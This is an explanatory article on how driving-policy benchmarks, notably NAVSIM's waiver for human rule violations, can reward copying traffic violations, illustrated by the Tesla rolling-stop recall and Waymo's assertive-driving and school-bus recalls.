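A KL penalty therefore tends to preserve common violations. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the ideal policy would still make rolling stops 1% of the time if each one lowered its reward by 2.1 points, about twice the reward it might get for arriving safely. A hard constraint would reduce the rate to zero, but no finite deduction would, because the penalised policy gives some probability to everything people do.

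Some recorded rolling stops may not be real. If a stationary car's estimated position shifts by one centimetre between snapshots a tenth of a second apart, the car appears to move at 0.1 m/s. A tester who counted any movement as a rolling stop would therefore include some drivers who had fully stopped.

### NAVSIM's waiver

NAVSIM, a benchmark for policies that plan a car's path from camera images, has a compromise for human rule-breaking. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, introduced it in the second version. The score for a four-second drive is

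score = (product of four rule checks) × (weighted average of five other checks)

The four rule checks cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and running red lights. The others cover progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort. If *m* is the policy's result on one check and *m*(human) is the recorded driver's, NAVSIM replaces *m* with

1 if *m*(human) = 0, and *m* otherwise

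In NAVSIM, a policy automatically passes any check that the human driver failed completely. Cao and colleagues explain that the failure may be a labelling error, or the human may have had a good reason for it, such as getting round an obstacle by entering the opposite lane. *CodeWAM* (2026), which presents a newer planner, still uses this waiver. According to *DriveFuture* (2026), NAVSIM also penalises collisions with static objects less heavily, and ignores collisions that aren't the tested car's fault when the other cars can't react.

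Unlike the Waymo benchmark's realism score, the waiver doesn't require the policy to repeat the human's mistake. A policy that stays on the road loses nothing if the log wrongly shows the human leaving it.

However, the waiver can reward a violation indirectly. Suppose the human ran a red light, and waiting for green would reduce a policy's progress result from 1 to 0.2. Progress has 5/16 of the weight in the average, so a policy that waited would score at most 0.75, while one that ran the light safely could score 1.

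The waiver can also treat a policy more leniently when the human's violation is larger. *CodeWAM* gives the thresholds for travel in an oncoming lane within one second: less than 2 m scores 1, from 2 m to just under 6 m scores 0.5, and 6 m or more scores 0. If the human travelled 5 m, there is no waiver, and a policy that did the same would lose half its score. But if the human travelled 6 m, the waiver applies, and a policy could stay in the oncoming lane for the whole drive without failing this check. Excusing a policy only up to the size of the human's violation would avoid this.

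Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* that the waiver applied to at least one check in 12.2% of NAVSIM's 103,288 training scenes.

| Check the human failed | Scenes | Share of all scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 9,982 | 9.7% |
| Red lights | 2,156 | 2.1% |
| Driving against traffic | 876 | 0.8% |
| Time to collision | 18 | 0.02% |
| At-fault collision | 10 | 0.01% |
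| Leaving the drivable area | 0 | 0% |

Most waivers concern lane keeping, which a driver fails by staying more than half a metre from the centre of the lane for two seconds outside an intersection. This is often harmless. Many of the red-light violations are probably errors in the data. If 2.1% of four-second drives really included one, these drivers would run a red light about every three minutes, which is hard to believe even for NAVSIM's scenes, which were selected for difficulty.

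The waiver causes more trouble when developers use the score to train a policy. Guo and colleagues studied GTRS, a planner that learns to rate 16,384 possible paths in each scene. When the human driver fails a check, GTRS's training labels mark every path as passing it. In the median scene with a lane-keeping waiver, 14,391 of those paths had failed the lane-keeping check before the labels changed.

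In new scenes where the waiver applied, the trained model typically ranked a path that kept its lane above one that left it 71% of the time, compared with 98% in similar scenes without a waiver. Further training with the original labels raised the 71% figure by 11–13 percentage points more than further training with the waived labels did. Training with the original labels also improved lane keeping, but it made successive plans less consistent and produced no clear difference in the overall score.

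A software fault shows how much the waiver can excuse. In *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that with certain software versions, a numerical error sent simulated paths kilometres off course, including the human's. The human reference then failed several checks in nearly every scene, so the waiver counted those checks as passed for every planner. A planner that drove straight ahead and ignored traffic scored 79.6 out of 100, while the replayed human drive scored 74.0. With a calculation that avoided the error, the planner scored 13.3 and the human drive 88.9. In a test on a smaller set of scenes, fixing the error restored a sensible ranking even with the waiver still on.

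Cao and colleagues acknowledge that human driving isn't always a gold standard for safety and that the waiver could hide important failures.

### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla deliberately built a common human violation into its Full Self-Driving (Beta) driver-assistance software. From October 2020, an optional setting let cars roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. A car could do this only if every approach had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction. Tesla listed these conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

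Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022, then recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the setting with a software update. The company knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the setting, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The recall report still states that entering the junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

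In 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 vehicles over a wider set of faults in the same software. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator's examples again included failing to stop completely at stop signs. The regulator evidently considered this a fault even though many people do the same.

### Waymo's assertive driving

SFist (2025) reported in June that Waymo's cars had begun rolling forward at crosswalks before pedestrians had finished crossing, a common human habit that is technically against the rules. In December, a Waymo manager told The Wall Street Journal that traffic rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, so Waymo's cars now cross the line to pass a stopped delivery truck, as people do. Waymo denied copying rolling stops and said its cars were designed to stop fully.

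That reasoning doesn't justify the illegal U-turn a Waymo made in front of police in San Bruno, California, in September 2025. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) linked such turns to the more assertive programming, but Waymo's manager wouldn't discuss individual incidents with the Journal. The officers couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver. EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style, Confirmed by Alphabet Unit* says a California law due to take effect in July 2026 would make operating companies liable for such violations.

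Waymo's violations around school buses had a different cause. Some cars stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that the software had classified the car as being in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The cars drove on to clear the way, not because the software was copying drivers who pass school buses illegally.

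Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses and still decided to recall the software that led its vehicles to do the same. The recall affected 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer said the company had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that its behaviour "should be better". Waymo therefore didn't treat a good overall safety record as enough to make this behaviour acceptable.

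In November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether Waymo's update was an adequate fix, because most of the violations had occurred after the company said it was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

That month, California also barred Waymo from its freeways. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that Waymo issued two more recalls days later, over closed freeway lanes and manually controlled traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that police sometimes need drivers to ignore the posted rules and follow an officer's instructions. In those situations, following the usual rule can be a mistake.

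### Being predictable without breaking the law

A car that drives like other people is easier to anticipate, but that doesn't justify copying every violation humans commit. Tesla's rolling stop worked only when the car had detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, so few people were around to benefit from its predictability. An illegal U-turn is likely to surprise other drivers. Children crossing in front of a school bus need traffic to stay stopped, even if some human drivers would pass the bus.

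At a stop sign, a car can slow down as gradually as people do, stop fully, and then take its turn promptly. Testers can compare its braking, the gaps it accepts and its timing with human data, and check separately that it stops. This rewards the human-like behavior that helps others coordinate with the car, without rewarding it for copying drivers who don't stop fully.

The two aims can still conflict. If everyone on a road drives 10 mph over the limit, a car that obeys the limit will force others to brake or overtake, but it would have to break the law to keep up with them. Measuring how closely the car matches human drivers can't determine which it should do.
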